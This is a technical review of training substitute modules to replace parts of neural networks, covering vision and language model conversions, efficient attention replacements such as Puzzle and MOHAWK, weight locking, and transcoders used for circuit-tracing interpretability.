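| ResNet-18 → MLP | 62.1% | 58.0% | 45.1% | 30.7% |
| DINOv2 → no attention | 72.6% | 70.4% | 66.0% | 47.2% |
| ResNet-50 → ResNet-18 | 73.8% | 70.4% | 61.5% | 61.1% |
| GPT-2 → recurrent network | 50.6 | 57.7 | 100.9 | 121.4 |
| GPT-2 Large → GPT-2 Small | 25.0 | 25.0 | 33.7 | 29.6 |

The sequential schedule fails because errors build up. The first module never matches its target exactly, and once it is frozen, the second receives its imperfect output. If the first module loses detail that the guide's second layer uses, the second module cannot recover it, and the third starts with even less. In the progressive schedule, the error at the third layer passes back through the first two modules, which can still change to supply the missing detail.

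Independent training avoids this build-up because every module trains on the guide's clean activations. Problems arise when the modules are put together and each receives the output of another new module for the first time. CKA probably makes this worse, because it gives a perfect score to a rotated version of the guide's activations. The first module may have learned to produce such a rotated version, while the second was trained only on the unrotated one. Direct matching would at least have trained the modules to use the same coordinates.

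Joint training has neither problem and comes closest to the progressive schedule, but its later modules have to learn from inputs that keep changing, because the early modules are still far from their targets. Subramaniam and colleagues think joint training would need to run much longer. For the MLP, the progressive schedule's 20 stages add up to 1,105 passes through the data before task training begins, and the first module trains in all of them. Some of the schedule's 4-point lead over joint training may come from the extra passes.

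Replacing the layers from last to first worked slightly less well than from first to last. The hardest layers to match in ResNet-18 were the last ones and three that shrink the grid of positions. Each stage needed its own learning rate and number of passes, which the researchers tuned by hand. An automatic rule for setting both gave similar results, with 61.0% for the MLP and a perplexity of 48.6 for the recurrent network.

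The sequential schedule left the MLP below the lower baseline of 33.4%, and ResNet-18 almost 8 points below its baseline. Both networks then trained for 100 passes with every weight free to change, but neither recovered from its poor starting weights. Extra training before the task therefore does not help by itself, which makes it less likely that the progressive schedule does better only because it trains for longer. The result also means that a good final score could come from good starting weights, whether or not they contain features from the guide.

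### Guides that have learned nothing

Subramaniam and colleagues repeated every conversion with an untrained guide to find out how much the results depend on what the guide has learned. An untrained ResNet-18 has no learned features to pass on, and it gets 0.1% of ImageNet pictures right, the rate expected from guessing. The last column below is the gain with an untrained guide as a share of the gain with a trained one, both measured against the baselines from the main results.

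| Conversion | Trained guide | Untrained guide | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 → MLP | 62.1% | 60.9% | 96% |
| DINOv2 → no attention | 72.6% | 70.4% | 69% |
| ResNet-50 → ResNet-18 | 73.8% | 71.6% | 55% |
| GPT-2 → recurrent network | 50.6 | 58.3 | 89% |
| GPT-2 Large → GPT-2 Small | 25.0 | 25.1 | 96% |

The paper's most impressive result was for the MLP, where training the guide accounted for about one point of the 29-point gain. The rest didn't require learned features. Neither did most of the gain in the recurrent network, although a trained guide was clearly better there.

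The other three conversions are less clear. In GPT-2 Large, both gains are small compared with their errors, so the 96% means little. For ResNet-50 and DINOv2, the trained guide's lead of about 2 points is several times the standard error and makes up between a third and a half of the gain. With D-MNN the lead makes up more of the gain, as an untrained ResNet-50 provides only about 32% of it. For DINOv2, the untrained guide's share is 48% or 35%, depending on which of two published scores for the trained guide is right. The higher score is identical to the ResNet-50 score, including its error, so it may be a copying mistake. The claim that most of the gain needs no learned features therefore holds for the MLP and the recurrent network under both measures, but not for every conversion.

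This may be because an MLP trains so badly on ImageNet that anything that gets its training onto a good path adds 20 points or more. ResNet-18 trains well by itself, so it gains less from a better start, and learned features account for more of the difference.

The guidance experiments show this can't be a general rule. An untrained transformer guide lowered a recurrent network's perplexity from 69 to 60, while a trained one lowered it to 40, so about two thirds of that gain depended on training. An untrained ResNet-50 guide did not improve a deep convolutional network without shortcut connections, but a trained one raised its top-5 accuracy (the share of pictures whose correct class is among the first five guesses) from 70% to 79%.

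In DINOv2 and GPT-2, a trained guide also helps in a way unrelated to matching. The conversion replaces only the attention components in a copy of the guide, so the new network keeps the guide's other weights, including those of its MLP components. These weights already contain much of what the guide has learned. The trained guide's lead in these two rows may partly come from them. If so, the new modules learned even less from the guide's features than the table suggests.

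### Inductive bias or a better start

An untrained network's architecture already determines which inputs it treats as similar. If a picture moves a little to the left, the activations of an untrained convolutional network mostly move with it, while those of an untrained MLP change in an unstructured way. Such tendencies, which favour some solutions over others before training, are called inductive biases. Subramaniam and colleagues argue that matching an untrained ResNet-18 teaches the MLP to respond to pictures the way a convolutional network does.

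A less interesting explanation is that any sensible target would have worked. Twenty layers of random matrices can easily shrink, blow up or scramble the signal passing through them, and matching almost any well-behaved network might fix this.

The results for ResNet-18 with different guides are some evidence against this explanation. Without a guide, ResNet-18 reaches 68.9% accuracy. An untrained ResNet-50 raised this to 71.6%, while an untrained MLP gave 68.1% and an untrained recurrent network 67.2%. If matching any network helped, all three guides should have raised accuracy. The paper presents the results for the two unsuitable guides as showing that a badly chosen guide does little harm, but they are also the best sign that the guide's architecture matters. The figures have no error bars, though, and ResNet-18 has little trouble with its signal even without a guide. A more direct test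 would be to convert ResNet-18 to an MLP using another untrained MLP as the guide. If accuracy still rose to around 60%, the gain would not depend on convolution.

The result also depends on what the new network is trained to match. Subramaniam and colleagues kept the same layer-by-layer replacement but used distillation, training the new modules to reproduce the guide's final output. With a trained guide, the MLP reached 59.1%, close to the result with CKA. With an untrained guide it reached 31.1%, worse than with no guide. An untrained classifier's outputs are nearly useless as targets, but its internal activations still reflect how convolutions respond to an image. For the recurrent network, distillation gave a perplexity of 75.5 with a trained guide and 135.6 with an untrained one.

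CKA does not seem to be essential. Subramaniam and colleagues also tried linear adapters, which are trained maps from each new layer to the guide's layer, similar to the small map r in FitNets. Using these, the recurrent network reached a perplexity of about 45 with either kind of guide, better than with CKA. DINOv2 without attention reached 68% to 69%, a few points worse than with CKA. This makes it more plausible that the benefit comes from matching internal activations in general rather than from the particular invariances of one similarity score.

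The inductive bias and the better start are compatible explanations. The guide plays no part in the last 100 passes, so anything it contributed must already be in the weights when task training begins. Those weights can store a bias towards treating shifted pictures alike as well as learned detectors for fur or wheels, and task training can keep or overwrite either. The guide may need to supply very little. In the random-noise experiment described by MIT CSAIL, a few steps of matching had a lasting effect even though noise contains no fur or wheels.

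Final accuracy is therefore a poor way to look for transferred features. One could instead fit a linear probe to the converted layers before task training. A high score would mean that class information had transferred from the guide, since no other step before the probe uses labels. The score should be low with an untrained guide, even though networks converted with trained and untrained guides end up only a point apart after full training.

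Testing whether a single new module can replace the old one is harder, because the guide's later layers would have to stay frozen. A CKA loss would then not be enough, and the new module would need to match the old module's outputs directly or be trained through the frozen layers, as Xu and colleagues did with BERT.

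## Replacing attention and other blocks in large language models

Every component of a transformer reads from and writes to the same residual stream, so an engineer can replace an attention or MLP component with another that has the same input and output sizes. In *Puzzle*, Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues (2024) at the chip company NVIDIA did this to make the 70-billion-parameter language model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct cheaper to run. They trained each new component to match the old one's output directly, then tested it inside the otherwise intact model, a test that the architecture conversions in the previous section lacked.

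### Training each substitute alone

Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers, each with one attention component and one MLP component. Puzzle considers six options for the attention. The original has eight key-value heads, which are sets of keys and values shared by groups of queries. Three alternatives reduce the number of heads to four, two or one, another replaces attention with a single matrix, and the last removes it. The nine options for the MLP are the original, narrower versions, a single matrix, and no MLP. That makes 54 combinations per layer and about 10¹³⁸ possible models.

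To train the substitutes, the researchers use blockwise local distillation. They run text through the intact guide network and give each substitute the activations that the original component received. Training then minimises

(the average of ‖o_guide − o_new‖²) / (the average of ‖o_guide‖²)

where o_guide is the output of the original layer and o_new the output of the layer with the substitute in it. A perfect copy scores 0, and a layer that always output zeros would score 1. The division puts layers with large and small outputs on the same scale.

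No substitute receives another substitute's output, so they can all train in parallel, and a billion tokens of text are enough. Attention substitutes train with the original MLP frozen, and MLP substitutes train with the original attention frozen. A layer therefore needs 11 trained components rather than one for each combination of attention and MLP. Unlike the CKA loss in the previous section, squared error requires every substitute's output to use the guide's coordinates.

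### Choosing and combining the parts

To score a substitute, Bercovich and colleagues put it into the guide, leave everything else unchanged, and measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities. They estimate the damage from a whole set of replacements by adding up the individual scores. The search then picks one option j for each layer i to minimise

Σᵢ score(i, j)

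while keeping total memory and running time, measured on the actual chip, within set limits. A standard solver finds a good answer in seconds.

The last step is to train the whole assembled model to imitate the guide's next-token probabilities and its activations after each layer. In trials with about 5 billion tokens, this raised the model's average score from 82.6 to 84.2, while training on ordinary next-token prediction lowered it to 77.8.

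The table shows how much the local stage achieves before this final training. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. MT-Bench grades conversations out of 10, and the average rescales this grade to be out of 100.

| Model | MMLU | MT-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, intact | 81.7 | 8.93 | 85.5 |
| Substitutes, local training only | 78.4 | 8.67 | 82.6 |
| Substitutes, after whole-model distillation | 80.2 | 8.99 | 85.1 |
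| Llama-3.1-8B, intact | 69.4 | 8.34 | 76.4 |
| Substitutes, local training only | 65.3 | 7.29 | 69.1 |
| Substitutes, after whole-model distillation | 65.5 | 8.25 | 74.0 |

The 70B model's substitutes kept about 97% of the average score before they had been trained together. After another 45 billion tokens of whole-model distillation, Nemotron-51B kept 98.4% of the original's performance averaged over eleven benchmarks. It did worst on summarising news, at 93.4%. It produced 1.8 to 2.2 times as many tokens per second on each chip as the original.

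These figures overstate how well the substitutes reproduce the old components, because the search can choose to replace components that matter little. The researchers repeated the search with only two options, keeping a component or deleting it. At about the same speed and without any training, the resulting model scored 75.4% on MMLU. Its score fell by 6.3 points, compared with 3.3 points when trained substitutes were used, so local training recovered about half of a fairly small loss.

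Nemotron-51B's accuracy depended heavily on which substitute went in each layer. A model built from randomly chosen trained substitutes from the same library, and matched for speed, scored only 66.0% on MMLU after 10 billion tokens of whole-model distillation, compared with 79.7% for Nemotron-51B after the same amount of training. The search left layers 16 to 42 mostly unchanged and cut computation in the layers before and after them. It removed attention completely from some layers but never removed a whole MLP.

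NVIDIA has since used the method on other models. A version of Llama-3.1-405B built to run 1.5 times as fast kept 99.5% of the original's average score. A simpler variant of the method, which uses the same design in every layer, cut Nemotron-H from 56 to 47 billion parameters and kept 99.94%.

### From attention to a fixed-size memory

Puzzle's attention substitutes are mostly slimmer versions of the original. A more radical change is to replace attention with a recurrent layer. Attention has to store keys and values for every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. A state-space layer keeps a state h of fixed size instead:

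hₜ = αₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ and yₜ = Cₜhₜ

Here xₜ is the input at token t, yₜ is the output, and αₜ sets how much of the old state the layer keeps. The layer computes αₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ from the input.

Bick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers to SSMs*, start from the observation that both kinds of layer can be written as Y = MX. The rows of X are the tokens' vectors, and the entry Mₜₛ is the weight of token s in the output for token t. For attention, M is softmax(QKᵀ/√d). Expanding the recurrence gives, for every s up to t,

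Mₜₛ = (αₛ₊₁ × … × αₜ)(Cₜ · Bₛ)

The two matrices can therefore be compared entry by entry, even though the layers work differently. The method, called MOHAWK, has three stages:

1. Match the mixing matrices by minimising ‖M_guide − M_new‖ in each layer.
2. Match the output of the whole component by minimising the distance between the old and new output vectors.
3. Copy the guide's remaining weights, including its MLPs, and train the complete model to imitate the guide's next-token probabilities.

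In the first two stages, each layer receives the guide's activations, as in Puzzle. Bick and colleagues converted Phi-1.5, a 24-layer model with 1.3 billion parameters, using 3 billion tokens. The converted model scored 71.7% on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, while a state-space model of similar size trained in the ordinary way scored 60.9%. The converted model was still weaker than Phi-1.5 overall. Using only the third stage gave much worse results.

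In *Attention Editing*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) simplify this recipe by matching only the attention component's output, not the matrices, using Puzzle's normalised loss. They keep the matrix that writes this output to the residual stream and start nearly everything else in the component from random weights. One of their designs stores a compressed code for each token instead of full keys and values. The other limits attention in five of every six layers to the last 128 tokens. They used 2 billion tokens for the local stage and 6 billion for whole-model distillation. Training stalled when they tried whole-model distillation from the start.

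Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Distill-then-Replace*, skip the final training. They train a linear-attention substitute for every layer on only about 100 million tokens. Linear attention also keeps a fixed-size memory. They then try each substitute in turn on a validation set for one task, keep the replacement that scores best, and repeat until accuracy falls below a chosen limit. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the whole process took 15 hours on one chip.

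The table shows what these conversions cost. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and GSM8K of school mathematics problems.

| Guide | New attention | Tokens | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | State-space, 20 of 24 layers | 5 billion | Average of several | 67.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 128-token window, 5 of 6 layers | 8 billion | MMLU | 74.5 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Compressed, all layers | 8 billion | MMLU | 74.5 | 71.8 |
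| Qwen3-30B | 128-token window, 5 of 6 layers | 8 billion | MMLU | 78.7 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | Compressed, all layers | 8 billion | MMLU | 78.7 | 77.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Linear, 16 of 28 layers | 0.1 billion | BoolQ | 78.6 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Linear, 6 of 28 layers | 0.1 billion | GSM8K | 63.9 | 59.6 |

Whether a layer can be replaced depends on the task. The last two rows use the same model and the same library of substitutes, and both allow a drop of up to 5% on the validation set. Within that limit, the model could have most of its attention layers replaced for yes-or-no questions, but only six for arithmetic. The losses in the Qwen3 models also varied by task. When allowed to reason before answering, the 8B conversions lost less than 2 points on GSM8K but nearly 5 on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions.

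### When separately trained parts meet

A locally trained substitute learns from the guide's activations, but in the assembled model it receives the output of other substitutes, which can cause errors. Suppose the first block of a guide outputs 1 for some texts and 2 for others, and the second and third blocks each square their input. The substitutes for these two blocks can only compute straight lines. The second learns 3x − 2, which is exact for inputs of 1 and 2, and the third learns 5x − 4, which is exact for 1 and 4. Only the first substitute makes errors on the guide's activations, and its outputs are 0.2 too high.

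| After block | Guide | Substitutes in a chain | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1.2 and 2.2 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 1 and 4 | 1.6 and 4.6 | 4.2% |
| 3 | 1 and 16 | 4 and 19 | 7.0% |

The error grows at each step even though the second and third substitutes had a local loss of zero. Whole-model distillation can repair the chain by changing the second substitute to 3x − 2.6, which turns 1.2 and 2.2 into 1 and 4. But the repaired substitute no longer works in the guide, where it would output 0.4 and 3.4. Good scores after whole-model distillation are therefore weak evidence that each part could replace the original on its own, and scores from the local stage are better evidence.

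In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) replaced all 28 MLPs of Qwen3-0.6B with modules of a very different design, each trained separately on web pages. In the assembled model, perplexity rose from 14.9 to 21.8 on similar web pages and from 21.5 to 182 on Wikipedia articles. Whole-model distillation lowered these figures to 14.9 and 23.4, and three times as much distillation returned the Wikipedia figure to 21.5.

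Puzzle's local stage did much less damage, probably because it left many components in place, chose the rest by their measured effect, and built its substitutes from the original weights. The much larger rise on Wikipedia suggests that the substitutes copied the MLPs mainly on text like their training data.

Interactions between substitutes also make it hard to predict which replacements will work together. Xia and colleagues' step-by-step search produced clearly better models than ranking the layers once by how much damage each replacement does alone. It also beat a fixed ranking based on linear probes. With ten of 28 layers replaced, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 70.2% on questions about medical papers using the search and 66.4% using the probe ranking. Puzzle's sum of individual scores also leaves out these interactions, which is another reason Puzzle needs the final training.

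### Looking things up in the text

Recurrent substitutes fail most consistently at retrieval, which means finding a particular item earlier in the text. Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, converted Llama-3.2-1B with a version of MOHAWK and varied how many of its 512 attention heads they kept. An attention component has several heads that work in parallel, each with its own queries. In the key-value test, the model gets a list of pairs such as "scallops: 50" and has to give the number for one of the names. In SWDE, it has to extract facts from web pages. The second column shows the average score on six tests of knowledge and common sense, as a share of the original model's score.

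| Heads kept | Knowledge tests | Key-value test | SWDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101% | 13.2% | 27.7% |
| 5 | 100% | 90.0% | 66.0% |
| 10 | 101% | 99.0% | 71.1% |
| 512 (original) | 100% | 99.3% | 78.6% |

The retrieval tests show that about 2% of the attention heads do something the recurrent layers cannot learn to do well. Judging by the knowledge tests alone, attention would seem completely replaceable. The researchers chose which heads to keep by switching off each one in the original model and measuring the drop on the key-value test, so part of the recovery on that test results from how the heads were chosen. They did not use SWDE to choose the heads, so the rise in the SWDE score from 27.7% to 71.1% is more convincing.

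The important heads come in two kinds. In a list that pairs items with numbers, a gather head combines a pair such as "scallops" and "50" into the vector of the line break that follows it. An aggregate head then searches all the line breaks for the one that matches the question and copies out its number. A fixed-size recurrent state has to compress the whole list before the question arrives, so it may lose the pair needed for the answer. Once the ten heads handled retrieval, the researchers could shrink the recurrent state to an eighth of its size with little loss, which suggests that much of it had been compensating for the missing attention.

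Even models that keep attention can lose some long-range recall. Nemotron-51B, which trained on texts of up to 8,000 tokens, kept over 96% of its guide's score on RULER, a long-context test, at 16,000 tokens, but got worse beyond 64,000. Its successor, Nemotron-49B, trained on an extra 10 billion tokens of long texts and kept 98% at 64,000 and 95% at 128,000. Most layers in one of Cheng and colleagues' designs cannot reach back more than 128 tokens, but their conversions were scored on exam questions and school mathematics, which test little of this kind of recall.

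### Does sparse attention predict what can be replaced?

In *From Sparsity to Simplicity*, Ren, Collins and colleagues (2026) propose that attention is easier to replace where it is sparse, meaning each token draws on only a few others. They tested this on DeiT, a family of 12-layer vision transformers in which attention becomes sparser with depth. They replaced three layers at a time with either Mamba, a state-space design, or an LSTM, an older recurrent network, and trained only the new parts. The largest model scores 81.8% on ImageNet when intact.

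| Layers replaced | Mamba | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| First three | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Second three | 81.0% | 74.1% |
| Third three | 81.1% | 74.9% |
| Last three | 81.8% | 76.2% |

The last three layers were the easiest to replace in all three model sizes, and replacing them with Mamba lost no accuracy. With LSTMs, accuracy rose steadily the deeper the replaced layers were. Depth itself, rather than sparsity, could explain this, because an error in the last layers has fewer layers left in which to grow. The researchers therefore also varied sparsity directly, by making the guide drop more or fewer image patches as it ran. The more it dropped, the smaller the accuracy gap between the guide and a copy with all its attention replaced. This supports their idea, though dropping patches also lowers the guide's own accuracy and so leaves less to lose. The earlier *FAR* (Ren, Hu and colleagues, 2025)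 replaced all of DeiT's attention with LSTMs after longer training. The smallest model gained a point of accuracy, while the two larger ones lost about two points.

How easily an attention head in a language model can be replaced probably depends on whether a simple rule can predict which tokens it will need. Sparsity alone is unlikely to be enough to predict this. A head that always attends to the previous token is sparse and easy to imitate with a small memory. But an aggregate head, which attends mainly to a few line breaks and picks out one of them, is about as sparse as attention gets and is still among the hardest to replace. When a sparse head's target depends on a question at the end of the text, the memory would have to keep everything until then.

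### The same outputs, but harder to train

Two networks that give the same outputs may still learn differently. For example, a model might multiply its input by w₁ and then by w₂. The weights (1, 1) and (0.01, 100) both turn an input of 1 into 1. Suppose each pair is then trained towards an output of 2 with one step of gradient descent on half the squared error, using a step size of 0.1. The first pair becomes (1.1, 1.1) and outputs 1.21, which is closer to the target. The second becomes about (10.01, 100) and outputs about 1,001.

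Sakamoto and colleagues, who work mostly at Apple, wanted to exploit such differences deliberately, so that a company could publish a model's weights without making it easy for others to retrain. Anyone can spot and undo a simple rescaling of the weights, so they changed the structure instead. Their module has about as many parameters as the MLP it replaces, but arranges them in a chain of about 140 thin layers:

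hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + aᵢUᵢσ(Vᵢ norm(hᵢ))

Vᵢ compresses the vector to a few numbers, Uᵢ expands it again, σ is a simple nonlinear function, aᵢ is a trained number, and norm rescales its input. Running the chain takes about as much arithmetic as the original MLP, but training it requires storing activations for every thin layer.

The fairest comparison is Qwen3-1.7B, where the locked and original models started with almost the same perplexity on Wikipedia text, although the locked model's MMLU score had fallen from 55.4% to 48.5%. The researchers then trained both models on that text at four learning rates. The original reached the locked model's best loss with a tenth of the tokens, and the locked model never reached the original's best loss. Turning the chains back into ordinary MLPs is possible, but takes about as much compute as the locking did.

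These modules were designed to be hard to train, so ordinary substitutes may not have the same problem. Nemotron-49B's score on Arena Hard, a test of difficult user requests, rose from 65.8 to 82.1 after a short round of training on human preferences. The model that guided its training scored 71.7 without that extra round. These results show that the new model can learn further, but a separate test is needed to tell whether it learns as easily as the original would.

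### Blocks as units and the features inside them

The locked MLPs are good evidence that the rest of a model does not depend on how a block works internally. None of the thin layers corresponds to a neuron in the original MLP, but the model still predicts text about as well after the parts are trained together. Similarly, a layer with access to only 128 tokens cannot reproduce the original's long-range attention patterns. Blocks are modular in that a different mechanism can perform most of their function.

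Local distillation trains the substitute to write the same vectors to the residual stream as the original block, because later layers still depend on them. Success therefore shows that a new mechanism can learn to write the original block's features, but not that another model would have learned them by itself. A substitute that matches well may even mislead researchers about how the original block computed its output, which is a concern for substitutes built to be interpretable.

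Puzzle's substitutes are weaker evidence about how a block works internally because they reuse much of the original block. A narrower MLP starts with the neurons that contributed most to the original MLP's output, and attention with fewer key-value heads starts with averages of the original heads. Bercovich and colleagues also repeated the local stage using only Project Gutenberg books, mostly literary works, and the assembled model still scored 74.8% on MMLU. They take this as a sign that the method is robust to the choice of training text. But the model made only by deleting components scored 75.4%, so substitutes trained on literature may have added nothing on this test. As with the Wikipedia result, a substitute seems to learn to reproduce what a block does only for the kinds of text it trains on.

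The boundaries of a function also may not match the places where a network is easy to cut. Retrieval in Llama-3.2-1B depended on a few heads scattered over many layers, but not on most of the other heads in the same attention components. A gather head has to be in an earlier layer than the aggregate head that uses its result. The useful unit for this function is therefore a set of individual heads that work together across layers, rather than a whole attention component.

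## Replacing a language model's MLP layers with sparse, readable modules

Researchers also replace MLP layers to explain how a language model works, rather than to make it more efficient. An MLP's neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. If a module with more readable parts can do the same job, researchers can study those parts instead. A more efficient attention layer only has to work, but a module used to explain the model must also reach its output in the same way as the original, or the explanation is wrong.

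### Transcoders

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used substitutes called transcoders in *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024). A transcoder takes the MLP's input x and predicts its output:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

As in a sparse autoencoder, z holds the activations of many features, most of them zero, and each feature detects one direction in the input and writes one vector to the output. In a common version, training minimises

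the average over tokens of ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term is direct matching. The second penalises active features so that only a few contribute to each output, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Other versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations.

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations from themselves, so it doesn't model how the MLP produced them. A transcoder does, which lets researchers trace one feature's effect on another. Leaving aside attention and the rescaling of activations between layers, an earlier feature s contributes

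zₛ × (dₛ · eₜ)

to the input of a later feature t, where dₛ is the vector that s writes and eₜ is the direction that t detects. The first factor depends on the text, while the second is the same for every text. In models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders.

### Features that write to several layers

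With a separate transcoder for each layer, near-copies of the same feature often turn up in one layer after another. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one such chain has seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, avoid these chains with a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and y(ℓ) is the MLP's output there, then

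a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = the sum over all layers k ≤ ℓ of D(k→ℓ) a(k)

JumpReLU keeps a value that exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise outputs zero. The matrix D(k→ℓ) holds the vectors that layer k's features write to layer ℓ. All layers train together to minimise

Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖Dᵢ‖ aᵢ(ℓ))

where Dᵢ joins all the vectors that feature i writes into one long vector, and c is a constant. The function tanh levels off at 1, so the penalty roughly counts the active features.

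The team at Anthropic trained these transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest one for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. A transcoder for Haiku with 30 million features had an average of 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

### Full and local replacement

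Ameisen and colleagues build two kinds of replacement model, which Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* calls full and local. In the full replacement model, the transcoder replaces every MLP, and attention works as usual. The transcoder was trained only on the original model's activations, so its errors can accumulate from layer to layer, like those of the separately trained substitutes in the previous section.

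The largest full replacement of the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were limited to ones where the original was right but less than 80% confident. This excludes the easiest tokens, so agreement could be higher on ordinary text. Larger transcoders did better, and cross-layer transcoders did better than per-layer ones. But even the largest replacement is not a reliable substitute for the original, because it changed the prediction on half of these prompts.

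To build a local replacement model for a single prompt, the researchers first run the original model on that prompt and record where each attention head attends, the divisors in the normalisation steps, and the transcoder's error at every MLP. They then fix the attention and normalisation at the recorded values and add the recorded errors to the transcoder's outputs. The resulting model matches the original exactly on that prompt.

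Even a transcoder that always output zero would produce this match, because the error term would then contain the MLP's whole output. The match is therefore no evidence that the transcoder is good. The transcoder should be judged by how much of the prediction comes from features and how much from the error terms.

In the local model, attention and normalisation are fixed, so the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens instead of to the error terms. For one example prompt, it was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer ones. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports about 0.8 for cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.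 The score describes the local model and doesn't measure how well the full replacement predicts text.

The method fails on some prompts. When Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph did not show where the refusal came from. Holding attention fixed also hides any computation that determines where the model attends. When asked to choose the year World War II ended, Haiku correctly picked option B. The graph showed only that information had come from the tokens after "(B)", not how the model had recognised 1945 as the right answer.

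### Testing a graph by changing the model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues test it by altering features in the original model. For the sum 36 + 59, Haiku's graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers reversed the sign of the "ends in 6" features, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was unchanged, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the "ends in 9" features should then have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. These results support the separation into paths more than the exact arithmetic.

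They also removed every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time. The rank correlation between a feature's influence in the graph and the measured effect of its removal on later features was 0.72. In a stricter test, they made the same change in the local model and the original model and compared the downstream effects. One layer later, the two effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the normalised error was already about 0.4. The mismatch grew considerably over further layers.

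Some of the successes were almost guaranteed. Attention stays fixed during these tests, so if feature A writes in a direction that feature B detects, suppressing A will nearly always suppress B. Changes in feature C and the final answer are a better test of the graph's predictions. The researchers also usually changed several related features together, tried several ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect. They often had to push activations below zero to change the output noticeably. The interventions therefore support the broad outline of a mechanism better than its individual steps.

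### Good layers, worse predictions

A transcoder is trained to reconstruct each layer's output, but a replacement model has to preserve the final prediction. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) measures the two separately. Its reconstruction metric is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the squared error divided by the variance of the MLP's output. Its replacement metric is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities of the original and the replacement model.

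They compared transcoders with a much simpler substitute, the original MLP with only the strongest 50 or so neuron activations kept for each token. In the gated MLPs of current models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or negative, so they counted each neuron as two features. Without further changes, this substitute performed poorly. On Gemma 3 4B, its KL divergence was high and its FVU was above 1, which is worse than always outputting the average. Ameisen and colleagues had also found neurons worse than transcoders on both measures.

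Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained one matrix W per layer, plus a constant shift, to correct the pruned output y:

ŷ = Wy + b

The KL divergence fell below that of the transcoders, while the FVU stayed much higher. Adding more trainable terms improved the FVU but not the KL divergence. Other models showed the same pattern. Some of what a transcoder learns to reconstruct a layer therefore seems not to affect the model's predictions, like the idle third neuron in the first section's toy network.

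The comparison favours the neurons in one way, because the correction was trained partly on the KL divergence itself, while transcoders are normally trained only on reconstruction and sparsity. A similar correction might help transcoders too. The result still shows that the layer with the lower reconstruction error is not always the better replacement.

### Transcoder features that copy a neuron

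Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features are single neurons of the original MLP. They call a feature a neuron feature if the direction it detects and the vector it writes both have a cosine similarity above a threshold (0.6 or 0.7) with those of the same neuron. In one transcoder two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, only 8.9% of features met the 0.6 threshold, but they accounted for 63.8% of all feature activations. The share depends on the model, the layer and the threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, neuron features made up between 14% and 59% of active features in the later halves of 13 transcoders, and usually less in the earlier halves.

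These neuron features account for most of the resemblance between a transcoder and the MLP's actual computation. The researchers measured this with the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. The neuron features alone also scored about 0.3, while all the other features together scored about 0.05. Even the whole transcoder therefore responds to small input changes quite differently from the MLP.

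They also trained pairs of transcoders from different random initializations to see which features recur. The table gives results for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, with a threshold of 0.7.

| Type and number of features | Recurring features | Neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 |
| Top-k, 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 |
| JumpReLU, 262,000 | 67,000 | 13,000 |

In the smallest transcoder, 7,600 of the 9,800 recurring features were neuron features, and a dictionary about thirty times larger added few stable ones. But the JumpReLU transcoder had far more recurring features than neuron features. Circuit tracing uses JumpReLU, so the claim that only neuron features are stable doesn't apply there. Nobody has explained what the recurring features that aren't neuron features are.

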